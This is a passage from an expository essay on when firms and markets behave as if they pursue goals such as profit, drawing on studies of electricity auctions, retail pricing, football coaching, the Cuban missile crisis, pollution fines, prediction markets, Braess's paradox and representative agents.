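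This judgment concerns a record that nobody could read in full. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI systems, and Grinbaum notes that it remains an open question whether the exchanges they selected are representative. Also, nobody has compared how well the two descriptions predict new behaviour.

The descriptions also suggest different ways of stopping such an effort. If the agents were following one leader, removing that leader should have ended it. But according to Grinbaum, others took over when coordinators disappeared, so cutting off the message board would probably have been more effective.

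## Firms: where profit-seeking predicts and where it fails

Economists usually describe a firm as one agent that maximises profit, though few believe that managers work out the most profitable choice every time. They treat the firm as an as-if maximiser, meaning it behaves as though it were maximising some quantity, whatever process produces the behaviour. One defence is that competition removes firms that don't act profitably. Another is that a theory can rest on unrealistic assumptions as long as its predictions are accurate.

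### Survival of the profitable

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, illustrated the argument from competition with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so someone who knows which one can predict where the traffic will be later, although none of the travellers planned it. If the petrol stations are moved to another road, the later traffic will be there instead, without any traveller having changed course.

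A firm needs profit to keep operating. Suppose wages rise and every manager keeps the same number of staff. Firms that use many workers for each machine now have higher costs than their competitors, so more of them close, and the average surviving firm uses fewer workers. An economist who assumed that every firm maximises profit would have predicted the same result. But this prediction applies to the population of firms and gives no reason to expect any particular firm to change.

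Firms can also survive without maximising profit. They have to make a profit, but even a badly run firm can do that if its competitors are run no better. Alchian doubted that managers could even use "maximise profit" as a guide when each option has a range of possible results. He thought that they often copy whatever has worked for others, which is how he explained customary mark-ups. Trial and error won't lead them to the best policy if conditions change before they can compare results. He therefore warned that economists can trust their predictions about a tax or a minimum wage only as far as firms were already close to the best policy.

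Competition selects for profitable behavior only if firms differ, unprofitable ones close, and the survivors keep doing what made them profitable. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares a firm's routines to genes because they store what the firm has learned. Unprofitable firms often stay open, since a city-owned utility or the subsidiary of a rich parent can lose money for years. Even a firm's long survival is weak evidence of good decisions. In an example Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing, and the players who are ahead are ahead only by luck.

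*One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that evolutionary economists and mainstream defenders of maximisation both admire Alchian's article. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as saying that firms cannot maximise profit rationally but that economists can model them as if they did. Modelling firms this way seems reasonable for an industry with many firms and frequent closures, but it is much riskier for predicting one retailer's next decision.

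### Judging a theory by its predictions

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we shouldn't test a theory by asking whether its assumptions are realistic. His example was an expert billiards player, who makes shots as if he could solve the equations for the paths of the balls. The player may say he just figures it out, but we can still predict his shots by solving the equations, because he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow get the same results. Friedman thought asking businesspeople how they set prices was about as useful as asking very old people why they had lived so long.

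Friedman's billiards example works because the player is already known to be an expert. The same equations would predict a beginner's shots badly, and a firm may be a beginner at a task that is new to it or makes up a small part of its business. Friedman's argument also requires the assumption that firms maximize profit to predict better than its rivals. He believed that it had done so in countless applications, but admitted that the evidence was scattered and extremely hard to document.

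Milton Friedman didn't expect one description of firms to suit every question. To predict how a tax would affect cigarette prices, he would have treated the manufacturers as perfect competitors, each too small to influence the price. That description would have failed under wartime price controls, because perfect competitors would have cut production when their costs rose and the legal price didn't. The cigarette companies increased production substantially, apparently because each wanted to protect its market share and brand.

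The Lucas critique also applies to Friedman's test when all the successful predictions date from before a change in policy. A manager who sets prices by adding 40 per cent to cost may come close to the most profitable price for years, until a tax changes what customers will pay.

### Contracts and routines

Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm is a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts between owners, managers, workers, lenders and suppliers. In their view, a firm has no aims of its own, and its behaviour, like a market's, is the outcome of many people's choices. They still assumed maximisation, but by those people instead of by the firm.

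If a manager owns the whole firm, spending $1,000 of its money on a nicer office costs her $1,000. If she sells 60 per cent of the shares, the same office costs her only $400, so we should expect her to spend more on it. If we treat the firm as a single profit-maximiser, we ignore the manager's share and miss both this change and the obvious remedies, which are to give her a larger stake or let someone else approve the spending.

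In a 1963 book, Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition whose members bargain over its goals. Sales staff want low prices and full shelves, while the finance department wants less money tied up in stock. The members seldom settle such conflicts for good. Instead, each department gets a target, and managers deal with the targets one at a time. They look for a new policy only when they miss a target, and they usually take the first one that seems good enough.

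They and a colleague, C. G. Moore, tested the idea by writing down the pricing rules of one department in a large store. For an ordinary item, the rule was to divide the cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $10 would sell for $16.95. In a sample of 197 invoices, the rules predicted 188 prices to the cent. A profit-maximising description would need an estimate of demand for every item and would probably predict less accurately.

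But the rule does not explain why the department divides by 0.6 or what would make it stop. If a cheaper shop opened across the street, someone who knew only the rule would predict no change. Cyert and March's wider theory predicts that managers will look for a new policy once they miss their sales target, and suggests that they will look first at small changes to the old one.

### Electricity bids in Texas

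Testing the profit description directly requires knowing a firm's most profitable choice, but outsiders rarely know a firm's costs. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) examines the Texas electricity market, where those costs could be estimated. Generating companies there sell most of their electricity under contracts. The grid operator then runs an auction to correct for late changes in demand, such as those caused by an unexpectedly hot afternoon. Each company submits a schedule of how much it would raise or lower its output at each price, and everyone trades at the price where supply meets demand.

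A company with more power to sell than it has promised under its contracts gains from a high price, so it should ask for slightly more than its cost. A company that has too little power to meet its contracts gains from a low price. The researchers estimated costs from each plant's fuel use, and estimated the contracts from the point where a company's bids crossed its cost curve. They then calculated each company's most profitable bids, given everyone else's, for weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003, leaving out periods when congestion had split the grid into separate markets.

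The table shows how much some of the companies gained in the evening hour, compared with staying out of the auction:

| Company | Best possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50% |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | $820 | 37% |
| City of San Antonio | $1,241 | $290 | 23% |
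| Guadalupe | $2,380 | $140 | 6% |

The profit description works fairly well for Reliant, but Guadalupe is much better described as staying out of the auction. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe could change one unit's output at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour, yet it offered extra power only at prices above $33 and would cut production only at prices below $11. Several other companies gained nothing, and two would have done better by not bidding.

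Lack of information doesn't explain the failures, even though the best bids are known only in hindsight. The researchers tested a simple rule that any trader could have followed, which was to choose the best bid against competitors' schedules from three days earlier. It would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, against $1,204 with hindsight.

The cost of using the information might explain why small companies stayed out. One trader estimated that a basic trading desk cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, or $114 for every hour of the year. If so, companies with more at stake should bid better, and they generally did. Each extra 1,000 megawatts of potential sales added about 52 percentage points to the share achieved, though two small city utilities, Brownsville and Bryan, were exceptions. The cost also doesn't seem to explain Guadalupe's bidding, which lost it about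 $2,240 in the hour studied. That was a busy time of day, but Guadalupe's average hourly loss would have to be about a twentieth of that amount to fall below the running cost of a desk.

Competition was slow to correct these mistakes, because the auction handled only 2 to 5 per cent of the state's electricity and a company could do badly there and still prosper. Hortaçsu and Puller found that bidding improved by only about 10 percentage points a year. In the periods with complete data, mostly in the first six months, supplying the auction cost 27 per cent more than necessary. The six companies that bid best caused about a fifth of the excess by using their power over prices. The rest came from companies that had priced cheap plants out of the auction. A regulator who assumed that all firms maximise profit would have concentrated on the large companies and missed most of the waste.

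Profit-seeking has been a better predictor in the electricity auction for England and Wales, where the last plant needed to meet demand sets the price for every plant. An owner of many plants can therefore gain by bidding higher for those that might be needed last, and *Strategic Bidding in a Multi-Unit Auction* reports evidence that owners did so.

In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2017) tried to describe both Reliant and Guadalupe with one model, in which firms differ in how far they think ahead. A level-0 firm offers no more than its contracts require. A level-1 firm makes its best bid assuming that all the others are at level 0, a level-2 firm expects a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. They estimated the likely levels of twelve firms from size alone. The smallest firm had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0.

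This model explained 67 per cent of the variation in the firms' actual profits, compared with 49 per cent for a model in which every firm made its best bid. Some of that advantage could have come from fitting the model to the same bids, so the researchers refitted it without the data from a two-month outage at a nuclear plant and used it to predict profits during the outage. It still predicted them better than the best-bid model. Only the firms that the model placed at higher levels recognised that the outage had given them more power over the price. The model that predicted best therefore still treats the firms as agents, but allows some of them to be much less competent than others.

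It also has different implications for mergers, which normally worry regulators because they leave fewer competitors. If a large firm's traders take over the bidding for a small firm's plants, more of the cheap plants will run. In the simulations, this made production more efficient overall. But when a medium-sized firm merged with a large one, the loss of competition outweighed this benefit.

### The same price in every branch

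Most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their shops, although customers and competitors vary a great deal from shop to shop. *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) estimates that the median chain gives up $16 million of profit a year compared with charging the most profitable prices in each shop.

The most profitable price depends on how sharply customers react to it. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts sales by e per cent, and the item costs the shop c, the best price is

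p = c × e / (e − 1)

Suppose an item costs £1, and that e is 2 in one branch and 3 in another. The best prices are then £2 and £1.50. If the chain charges £1.75 in both and each sells 100, it makes £150. At the best prices, it would make £156. The profit description gets the price wrong by 25 pence in each branch, but the chain loses only about 4 per cent of its profit on the item. A loss that small will rarely put a chain out of business, so the mistake may persist for decades despite competition.

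Profit-seeking roughly predicts the differences in average price between chains. The best description is therefore that each chain picks prices to suit its typical customers, then charges those prices in every branch. Chains in Argentina also price this way. Shops there have had to report their prices to the government daily since 2016, and the prices barely differ between branches of the same chain.

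The two descriptions lead to different predictions when one city introduces a tax on shops' sales. If each branch maximised its own profit, branches in that city would raise their prices. A chain with uniform prices may absorb the tax or raise prices slightly in every city, so shoppers elsewhere help pay for it.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow think managerial inertia is an important part of the explanation. But the chains may be unable to earn all of the $16 million. Even with very good data, it is hard to measure how customers in a single shop respond to prices, and managers often say pricing shop by shop is difficult. A chain that can't tell a shop where e is 2 from one where it is 3 isn't making a mistake by charging £1.75 in both.

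Car rental companies seem to have less excuse for forgoing profit. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite a field experiment by Cho and Rust, which found that the companies could earn more by charging less for cars with higher mileage and keeping their cars longer.

### Kicking on fourth down

David Romer tested the idea of maximisation on professional American football teams in 2006. These teams are firms under intense competition, and their coaches face the same kind of decision every week. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On the fourth, it can try for the remaining yards and risk handing over the ball where it stands, or kick, either for three points or to send the other team further back.

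Suppose a team is two yards from the goal line early in the game. A kick is almost certain to score three points. Trying for a touchdown, worth seven, succeeds about three times in seven, so both options are worth three points on average. But if the attempt fails, the other team starts two yards from its own goal line, whereas after a successful kick it usually starts much further forward. The team should therefore try for the touchdown, but most coaches kicked.

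Romer used first quarters from three seasons to calculate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. That early in a game, the score and the clock hardly affect the choice, so a coach who wants to win can aim for the most points. Fourth-down attempts were rare, so he used third-down plays to estimate their chance of success. Kicking was the better choice in 1,604 cases, and teams kicked in all but nine of them. Trying for a first down was better in 1,068 cases, but teams still kicked in 959.

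We can turn these counts into log scores by giving each description the hit rate it achieved:

| Description | Right, out of 2,672 | Log score per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the choice that is better for winning | 1,704 | −0.65 |
| Always kicks | 2,554 | −0.18 |
| Usually kicks, but less reliably when trying again is better | 2,554 | −0.15 |
| Coin toss | 1,336 (expected) | −0.69 |

The goal of winning barely beats the coin toss by itself. It still adds something to the habit, since teams were far more likely to try again when that was the better choice. The combined description never predicts an attempt, but it raises the total score by about 76 nats. (The rates come from the same decisions, so new ones would probably show a smaller gain.)

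Romer estimated that better fourth-down choices would bring a team about one more win every three seasons. Some of the apparent mistakes may not be real. The statisticians Ryan Brill, Ronald Yurko and Abraham Wyner have shown that estimates of a team's chance of winning are much less certain than sports analysts claim, so many fourth downs are too close to call. But teams seem to make poor choices elsewhere too. Hortaçsu and colleagues cite Massey and Thaler's finding that teams consistently overvalue the first picks in the annual draft of new players.

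Teams now go for it on fourth down much more often than they did in Romer's data, and many employ analysts to advise on the decision. Someone who still predicts "always kicks" would make many more errors today. The old figures can't show whether coaches had miscalculated or were protecting their jobs, since fans tend to blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a loss after playing it safe. An owner would want to know which it was, because a chart of the odds would help a coach who had miscalculated, but one who was afraid of being fired would need a more secure contract.

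### Three accounts of the missile crisis

The political scientist Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis in all of these ways. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the crisis ended after thirteen days when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Allison explained these events three times, treating each government first as a single rational actor, then as a set of organisations following routines, and finally as a group of officials bargaining with one another.

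If the Soviet Union is treated as a single actor, putting missiles in Cuba makes sense as a cheap way to catch up with the United States, which had far more long-range missiles. Shorter-range missiles could reach American cities from Cuba. The Soviet Union withdrew them when the blockade and the threat of an attack made them too dangerous to keep. An opponent who accepts this account should use believable threats and offers to change what the Soviet Union stands to gain or lose.

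Soviet troops built the missile sites in Cuba without camouflage and in the same layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. A single actor that wanted to surprise the Americans would have hidden the sites. Allison argued that the troops were following standard procedures written for the Soviet Union, where they had no need to hide. If he was right, an opponent should study the procedures, expect units to follow them even when they make no sense, and allow time for new orders to take effect.

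The bargaining account is clearest on the American side. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the missile sites, blockade the island or negotiate, and their views partly reflected their jobs. The President had publicly warned against placing such missiles in Cuba, and elections were a few weeks away, so doing nothing would have been politically dangerous. The blockade was the policy that enough of them could accept. On this account, an opponent should find out who inside the government wants a settlement and offer something that helps them win the argument. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev could present the public promise to his colleagues as a success.

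Allison wrote all three accounts after the event, when he could make each one fit. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued in 1992 that he had not stated the models precisely enough to show what they predict. We therefore can't give the models log scores, and the book doesn't prove that routines or bargaining explain more than goals do.

The choice between them still had consequences at the time. On 27 October, officers in Cuba fired a Soviet missile without permission from Moscow, shooting down an American plane and killing the pilot. Anyone who saw the Soviet Union as a single actor would have taken this for a deliberate escalation, and some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to strike back. Kennedy waited, which gave Khrushchev time to regain control of his forces. A retailer whose competitor suddenly halves its prices in one town has a similar choice. It can start a price war, or first find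 out whether the competitor's head office knows about the cut.

### Fining the firm or its managers

Regulators have to decide whom to punish when a company breaks the law. Suppose a paper mill can save $1 million by discharging untreated waste. The chance of being caught is 10 per cent and the fine is $15 million, so the expected fine is $1.5 million. A profit-maximising company would therefore treat the waste. But the mill's manager gains from dumping it, because she gets a $20,000 bonus for cutting costs and expects to have another job before any case is decided. Doubling the company's fine won't change her incentive unless somebody at head office responds by changing her bonus or checking the pipes.

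A personal fine of $300,000 would work better, because a 10 per cent chance of it costs her $30,000 on average. It would stop working if the company promised to pay it for her, since the company would then bear the fine. It would also do little if head office had set a budget that no honest manager could meet, because the next manager would face the same choice. In theory, fining the company works as well as fining the manager if the company can watch its managers closely and pass every penalty on to them.

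Companies respond to fines, including those imposed on other companies. In a 2005 study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as large as the effect on the fined mill. Penalties that didn't involve money had no detectable effect.

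The response of the other mills is good evidence for treating them as agents that respond to information. The fine took no money from them and changed only what they could expect from the regulator. If mills acted from habit, the others would have carried on as before, and if mills learned only from their own punishments, only the fined mill would have changed. However, a regulator who starts issuing fines may also be getting stricter in other ways, which makes the effect of the fine harder to isolate. In a later study, Shimshack and Ward found that fines also led mills to reduce pollution that was already below the legal limit. This makes sense if discharges vary unpredictably and managers want a bigger safety margin.

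The broader evidence on deterrence is weaker. In 2016, Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues reviewed research on corporate crime and found little consistent effect from single measures such as punitive sanctions. Combinations of measures reduced offending by both companies and the individuals in them. This may be because inspections, penalties and training reach different people in the firm, though the studies can't confirm this. Paper mills may be unusually easy to deter because they have to measure and report their own discharges, which makes violations hard to hide. Price-fixing and bribery leave no such record, and the people who know about them have good reason to keep quiet.

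### When to look inside the firm

The failed forecasts usually give the first hint of why profit-seeking didn't predict what a firm did. An analyst can sort them by the money at stake, since a firm that chooses well only when a lot is at stake may not be putting much effort into its other decisions. If most of the failures come from one department, the next step is to read its bonus scheme. A firm that makes the same choice in places with very different conditions is probably following a rule, and it helps to know who can change the rule and when they last did. Responses that always come in the same month suggest a budget cycle.

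Another warning is when a company contradicts itself, for example by announcing that it is leaving a market while its buyers sign new contracts there. It is often more likely that the buyers' targets haven't changed yet, or that a committee voted for incompatible things, than that the announcement is a bluff.

Anyone planning an intervention should also identify who in the firm it will affect. For a fine, this means asking whose budget will pay it. If the money comes from a central legal fund that plant managers never see, a prediction that assumes the firm maximises profit will probably overestimate the fine's effect.

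## Markets: what, if anything, they act as if they were pursuing

A market has no head office that sets its targets or keeps minutes we could read, but people still say that it expects a recession or wants lower interest rates. Most goals that people ascribe to markets this way are imprecise. In a few decentralised systems, though, we can prove that the participants' separate choices add up to exactly what one agent would do. Examples include one kind of betting market and a simple road network.

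### A betting market as one learner

Two people are betting on whether an event will happen. The first has £60 and gives it a probability of 0.8, while the second has £40 and gives it 0.3. They trade contracts that pay £1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so the price of a contract serves as the market's forecast. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out what follows if everyone uses the Kelly rule. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets, which is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If the price is m, someone who believes in a higher probability p stakes this share on the event:

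(p − m) / (1 − m)

Someone whose p is below the price stakes (m − p) / m against it.

At a price of 0.60, each bettor stakes half of what they have. The first pays £30 for 50 contracts and the second puts up £20 to take the other side, so supply equals demand. The price is also the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. The next price, for another event of the same kind, depends on who won:

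| | First bettor has | Second bettor has | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | £60 | £40 | 0.60 |
| If the event happens | £80 | £20 | 0.70 |
| If it doesn't | £30 | £70 | 0.45 |

Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for a single forecaster who is 60 per cent sure that the right probability is 0.8 and 40 per cent sure that it is 0.3. Her first forecast is 0.60. If the event happens, her confidence in 0.8 becomes 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60, or 80 per cent, and her next forecast is 0.70. The two bettors, however, hold the same beliefs as before, and the price has moved only because money has passed from one to the other.

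This imaginary forecaster is also a good one. Each time an event is settled, a bettor's wealth grows or shrinks according to how much better or worse their forecast was than the price. A lead of d nats over the price multiplies their wealth by e^d. The first bettor starts with £60 and can't end up with more than the £100 in the market, so their total log score can exceed the market's by at most ln(100/60), or 0.51 nats. For the second bettor the limit is 0.92 nats. These limits hold for any number of events, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. They work like the penalty of ln 50 for an analyst who tries fifty goals and keeps the best.

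All of this depends on how people bet. If both bettors staked everything they had, the price would still be 0.60, because £60 buys 100 contracts at that price and £40 covers the other side of those 100. But if the event happened, the first bettor would own all £100 and the second bettor's view would never affect the price again. The two markets have the same price until the first result, after which this one behaves like someone who makes up their mind after a single observation, while the other behaves like a careful learner.

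Beygelzimer and colleagues also assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price and don't treat it as information about what others know. They say there is no general description of markets without Kelly bettors. Many real gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. In a simulation of 100 bettors who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept swinging with recent results long after the true frequency was clear. The price closely matched the estimate of a forecaster who gave each past result 4 per cent less weight with every new round, a figure the researchers chose by hand to fit the curve.

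Describing the market as one learner also needs care when someone changes the market from outside. A gift of £20 from the first bettor to the second would lower the price to 0.50, although nobody had any news. In the single-forecaster description, the gift corresponds to a change in what the forecaster believed before seeing any evidence, so the translation still works in the sense of Jørgensen and colleagues. But an outsider who sees only the price can't tell a gift from news. If a newcomer arrives with £100 and a belief of 0.1, the price falls to 0.35, and a newspaper may report a loss of confidence even though no bettor has changed their mind.

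When a market has many bettors, treating it as one learner can save a lot of work. In another simulation, 100 full Kelly bettors started with equal wealth and beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, bettors with beliefs near two-thirds held most of the money. A single learner who began by treating all probabilities as equally likely would forecast (10 + 1) / (15 + 2), or about 0.65. This formula predicts the market price without any information about individual bettors' accounts. As with the thermostat, adding that the market "wants to be accurate" doesn't improve the forecast.

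### A road network that minimises something nobody wants

People might approve of the betting market's as-if goal, but in 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described a road network whose as-if goal seems perverse. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and each always takes 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

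The city then builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it gets from Start to End in about 40 minutes, so others follow. Eventually all 4,000 use both narrow roads and the link, and the trip takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, because either old route would take 85 minutes.

It would be wrong to say that the traffic is trying to minimise travel time, since total travel time has gone up from 260,000 minutes to 320,000. But there is a quantity that the drivers' choices do minimise. To find it, imagine putting the cars on each road one by one and recording how long the road takes each car, given only the cars already on it. For a narrow road, the times add up to about T²/200, and for a wide one to 45T. Before the link opened, the sum over all four roads was

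2 × 2,000²/200 + 2 × 45 × 2,000 = 220,000

With everyone using the link, the wide roads are empty and the sum is

2 × 4,000²/200 = 160,000

When a driver changes route, this sum changes by exactly as much as that driver's own trip. The first driver to take the link swaps a wide road that takes 45 minutes for a narrow one that takes 20.01, saving 24.99 minutes, and the sum falls by 24.99. Every selfish improvement therefore lowers it, and the drivers stop switching when no one can lower it further. The sum leaves out the delay that each driver causes to the cars already on the road, which is why it can fall while everyone's trip gets longer:

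| Drivers using the link | Trip by the link (minutes) | Trip by either old route (minutes) | Total travel time | Quantity the drivers jointly minimise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 65 | 260,000 | 220,000 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 260,000 | 197,500 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 270,000 | 180,000 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 290,000 | 167,500 |
| 4,000 | 80 | 85 | 320,000 | 160,000 |

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named such situations "potential games" in 1996. The potential is the number that changes in step with each participant's own payoff. *Large Population Potential Games* (Sandholm, 2009) extends the idea to crowds so large that one person's choice hardly matters, and notes that even people who look only one step ahead will reach an equilibrium. Drivers can therefore minimise the potential without knowing about it or about one another.

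The potential also correctly predicts the effect of a toll. Suppose the city charges drivers to use the link, and they dislike the charge as much as 22.5 extra minutes of travel. This adds 22.5 to the potential for each driver who uses the link, and the potential's minimum moves from 4,000 users to 500. Total travel time falls to 258,750 minutes, the lowest this network allows. A planner who believed that traffic was already minimising total travel time would have seen no reason for a toll.

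Still, working through the 4,000 drivers' choices would give the same figures, so the potential saves work but doesn't improve the prediction. Both methods also rely on the same simplifications, such as the assumption that everybody makes the trip whatever happens. When a fire destroyed a bridge in the French city of Rouen in 2012, drivers used the other bridges more, but the total number of crossings fell over the next two years, evidently because some people stopped driving across the river. Some real cases do resemble Braess's network, though. After Stuttgart invested in its roads in the late 1960s, traffic didn't improve until the city closed a section of a new road.

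Some markets with prices have a potential as well. Suppose that two firms sell the same product, that producing it costs them nothing, and that the price in pounds is 12 minus their total output. If each firm chooses the output that is best for it given the other's, each sells 4 units at £4. Their choices jointly maximise

12(a + b) − a² − b² − ab

where a and b are the two outputs. Joint profit would be highest if they sold 6 units between them, and buyers and sellers together would gain most if they sold 12. The firms settle on 8, which serves neither purpose.

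Many markets have no potential. If one shop always wants to match its neighbour's price and the neighbour always wants to charge a different one, their price changes can repeat in a cycle forever, so no number could rise with every move. For the same reason, no utility function fits a committee whose majorities form a cycle.

### What rational shoppers imply about total demand

Potential games are special cases. We might hope that in an ordinary market, if every shopper is rational, the shoppers taken together will at least behave like one rational shopper. They don't have to, as an invented economy of two people shows. A farmer owns ten loaves and likes to eat two loaves with each bottle of wine. A winemaker owns ten bottles and likes to drink two bottles with each loaf. Each sells what they own and spends the proceeds in their favourite proportions:

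| Price of a loaf and a bottle | Farmer buys | Winemaker buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 and £1 | 8 loaves, 4 bottles | 2.5 loaves, 5 bottles | 10.5 loaves, 9 bottles |
| £1 and £2 | 5 loaves, 2.5 bottles | 4 loaves, 8 bottles | 9 loaves, 10.5 bottles |

At each set of prices, the pair could have afforded the combined basket they chose at the other set, with £1.50 to spare. A single shopper with stable tastes would never choose this way. The pair want more bread when it is expensive because the higher price makes the bread-loving farmer richer.

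The example also undermines the common idea that a market seeks a balance between supply and demand. When both goods cost the same, the pair want exactly the ten loaves and ten bottles that exist. But if a loaf costs £2 and a bottle £1, they want half a loaf more than there is. If shortages push prices up, bread will become even more expensive, and the market will keep moving away from that balance.

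In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved how general the problem is. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their results in terms of excess demand, which is the amount people want at given prices minus the amount they own. Three properties of a rational individual's excess demand carry over to the total. It changes smoothly with prices, the value of planned purchases equals the value of planned sales, and doubling all prices doesn't change it. Debreu showed that for any pattern with these three properties, one can construct a set of rational consumers who would produce it, as long as no price gets too close to zero. Kirman and K. J. Koch found that any such pattern can arise even when everyone has the same tastes and almost the same income.

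Economists who model a whole economy nevertheless often use a "representative agent", an imaginary consumer whose purchases equal everyone's purchases combined. Kirman thinks this device "deserves a decent burial". Even if such a consumer exists today, she may not represent the same people after a change in policy. He cites a model by Paul Kupiec and Steven Sharpe in which a new rule limits how much investors can borrow to buy shares, but affects only some of them. One could construct a new representative agent for the market afterwards, but a prediction based on the old one would have been wrong. This is another case of the Lucas critique, because the numbers that describe the representative agent's tastes change with the policy.

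A government also cannot use the representative consumer's tastes to decide what is good for people. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison with two consumers and two situations. The representative makes exactly the purchases that the two make together, but she prefers the first situation while both real consumers prefer the second. Her preferences are constructed only to reproduce total purchases, so they need not match anyone's interests.

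When a single-agent model fails, economists may also blame the wrong part of it. Americans' total spending reacts less to changes in income than Friedman's permanent-income theory predicts for a single household. Some economists concluded that the theory was false, and others assumed increasingly complicated expectations for the household. But Richard Clarida found that a population of people of different ages, each following the theory and saving for retirement, could produce the observed smooth spending.

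Some exact representative agents do exist, under strict conditions. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, find that a representative agent can have preferences with the same structure as those of the people she represents only if everyone's utility is linear in what they receive, so that a tenth loaf is worth as much as the first. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households that couldn't fully insure themselves against bad luck or freely choose their working hours, then asked which single household would have made the same overall choices. That household would have needed either unstable tastes or a utility function with the wrong shape, in which an extra pound can be worth more to someone who already has more. Real American data often imply a similarly odd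 household. If an analyst lets the household's tastes change whenever the data change, she is again inventing a new desire to explain each surprise.

Large differences between people can make total demand more stable. Kirman reports a result by Jean-Michel Grandmont: if tastes are spread out widely enough, total demand becomes stable even if nobody maximises anything, as long as people stay within their budgets.

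### Traders who choose prices at random

In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated an auction with traders that picked their bids and offers at random. Each buyer had a value for the goods, each seller had a cost, and anyone could accept the best standing offer. When a rule stopped traders from buying above their value or selling below their cost, the random traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders in the same markets. The random traders did worse without the rule.

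A small invented market helps explain why. One buyer values an item at £10 and another at £6, while one seller's cost is £4 and another's is £8. The largest possible total gain is £6, which requires the £10 buyer to trade with the £4 seller. Suppose a random buyer and a random seller meet repeatedly. The buyer names a random price from zero up to their value, the seller names a random price from their cost up to £12, and they trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The £10 buyer and £4 seller have the widest range of acceptable prices, so they make the first trade about 71 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each of them trades with someone else, for a total gain of £4. The average total gain is about £5.40, or 90 per cent of the maximum, although none of the traders is trying to achieve anything.

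Treating this market as if it maximised the gains from trade would often correctly predict who ends up with the goods, but the high efficiency comes from the trading rules. Gode and Sunder knew this because the gains fell when they changed the rules. Someone who attributed the efficiency to shrewd traders, or to a wise market, might advise a government to leave the rules alone when changing them would help, or to relax the rule that produces the efficiency. The random traders also don't reproduce everything that human traders do. Their prices fluctuated more, and in later simulations, whether their average price approached the one that balances supply and demand depended on the particular buyers' values and sellers' costs.

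### Whether markets push back against price caps

People who think the market itself is an agent often point to price caps. When a government stops a price from rising, queues, worse goods and under-the-counter payments soon follow, as if the price had risen in another form. On this view, the market persists, adapts to obstacles and recovers from disruption, which we already treat as signs of agency in animals. The rival description refers only to the separate choices of buyers and sellers, and the useful question is whether the two descriptions ever lead to different predictions.

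Drivers' separate choices are enough to explain a queue for petrol. Suppose a cap holds petrol at £1.50 a litre, but filling stations have only as much as drivers would have bought at £2. A driver who only just thinks petrol is worth £2 saves £20 on a 40-litre tank, so if their time is worth £20 an hour, they will queue for up to an hour. The queue grows until it puts off enough people for the supply to go round. This account also predicts that the people in the queue will be those with large tanks and time to spare. "The market replaced the price with a wait" is a fair summary, but it doesn't predict who will queue.

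Sometimes the two descriptions lead to opposite predictions. Take the market in which the price is £12 minus total output, and suppose there is only one firm. It will sell 6 units at £6, because selling more would lower the price of every unit. If the government caps the price at £4, the firm can sell up to 8 units without lowering the price further, so it sells 8. The cap lowers the price and raises output without causing a shortage. Someone who expected markets in general to resist caps would have predicted a shortage, but someone who looked at the firm's own choice would have predicted the increase in output. Governments cap the prices of water and electricity networks partly for this reason.

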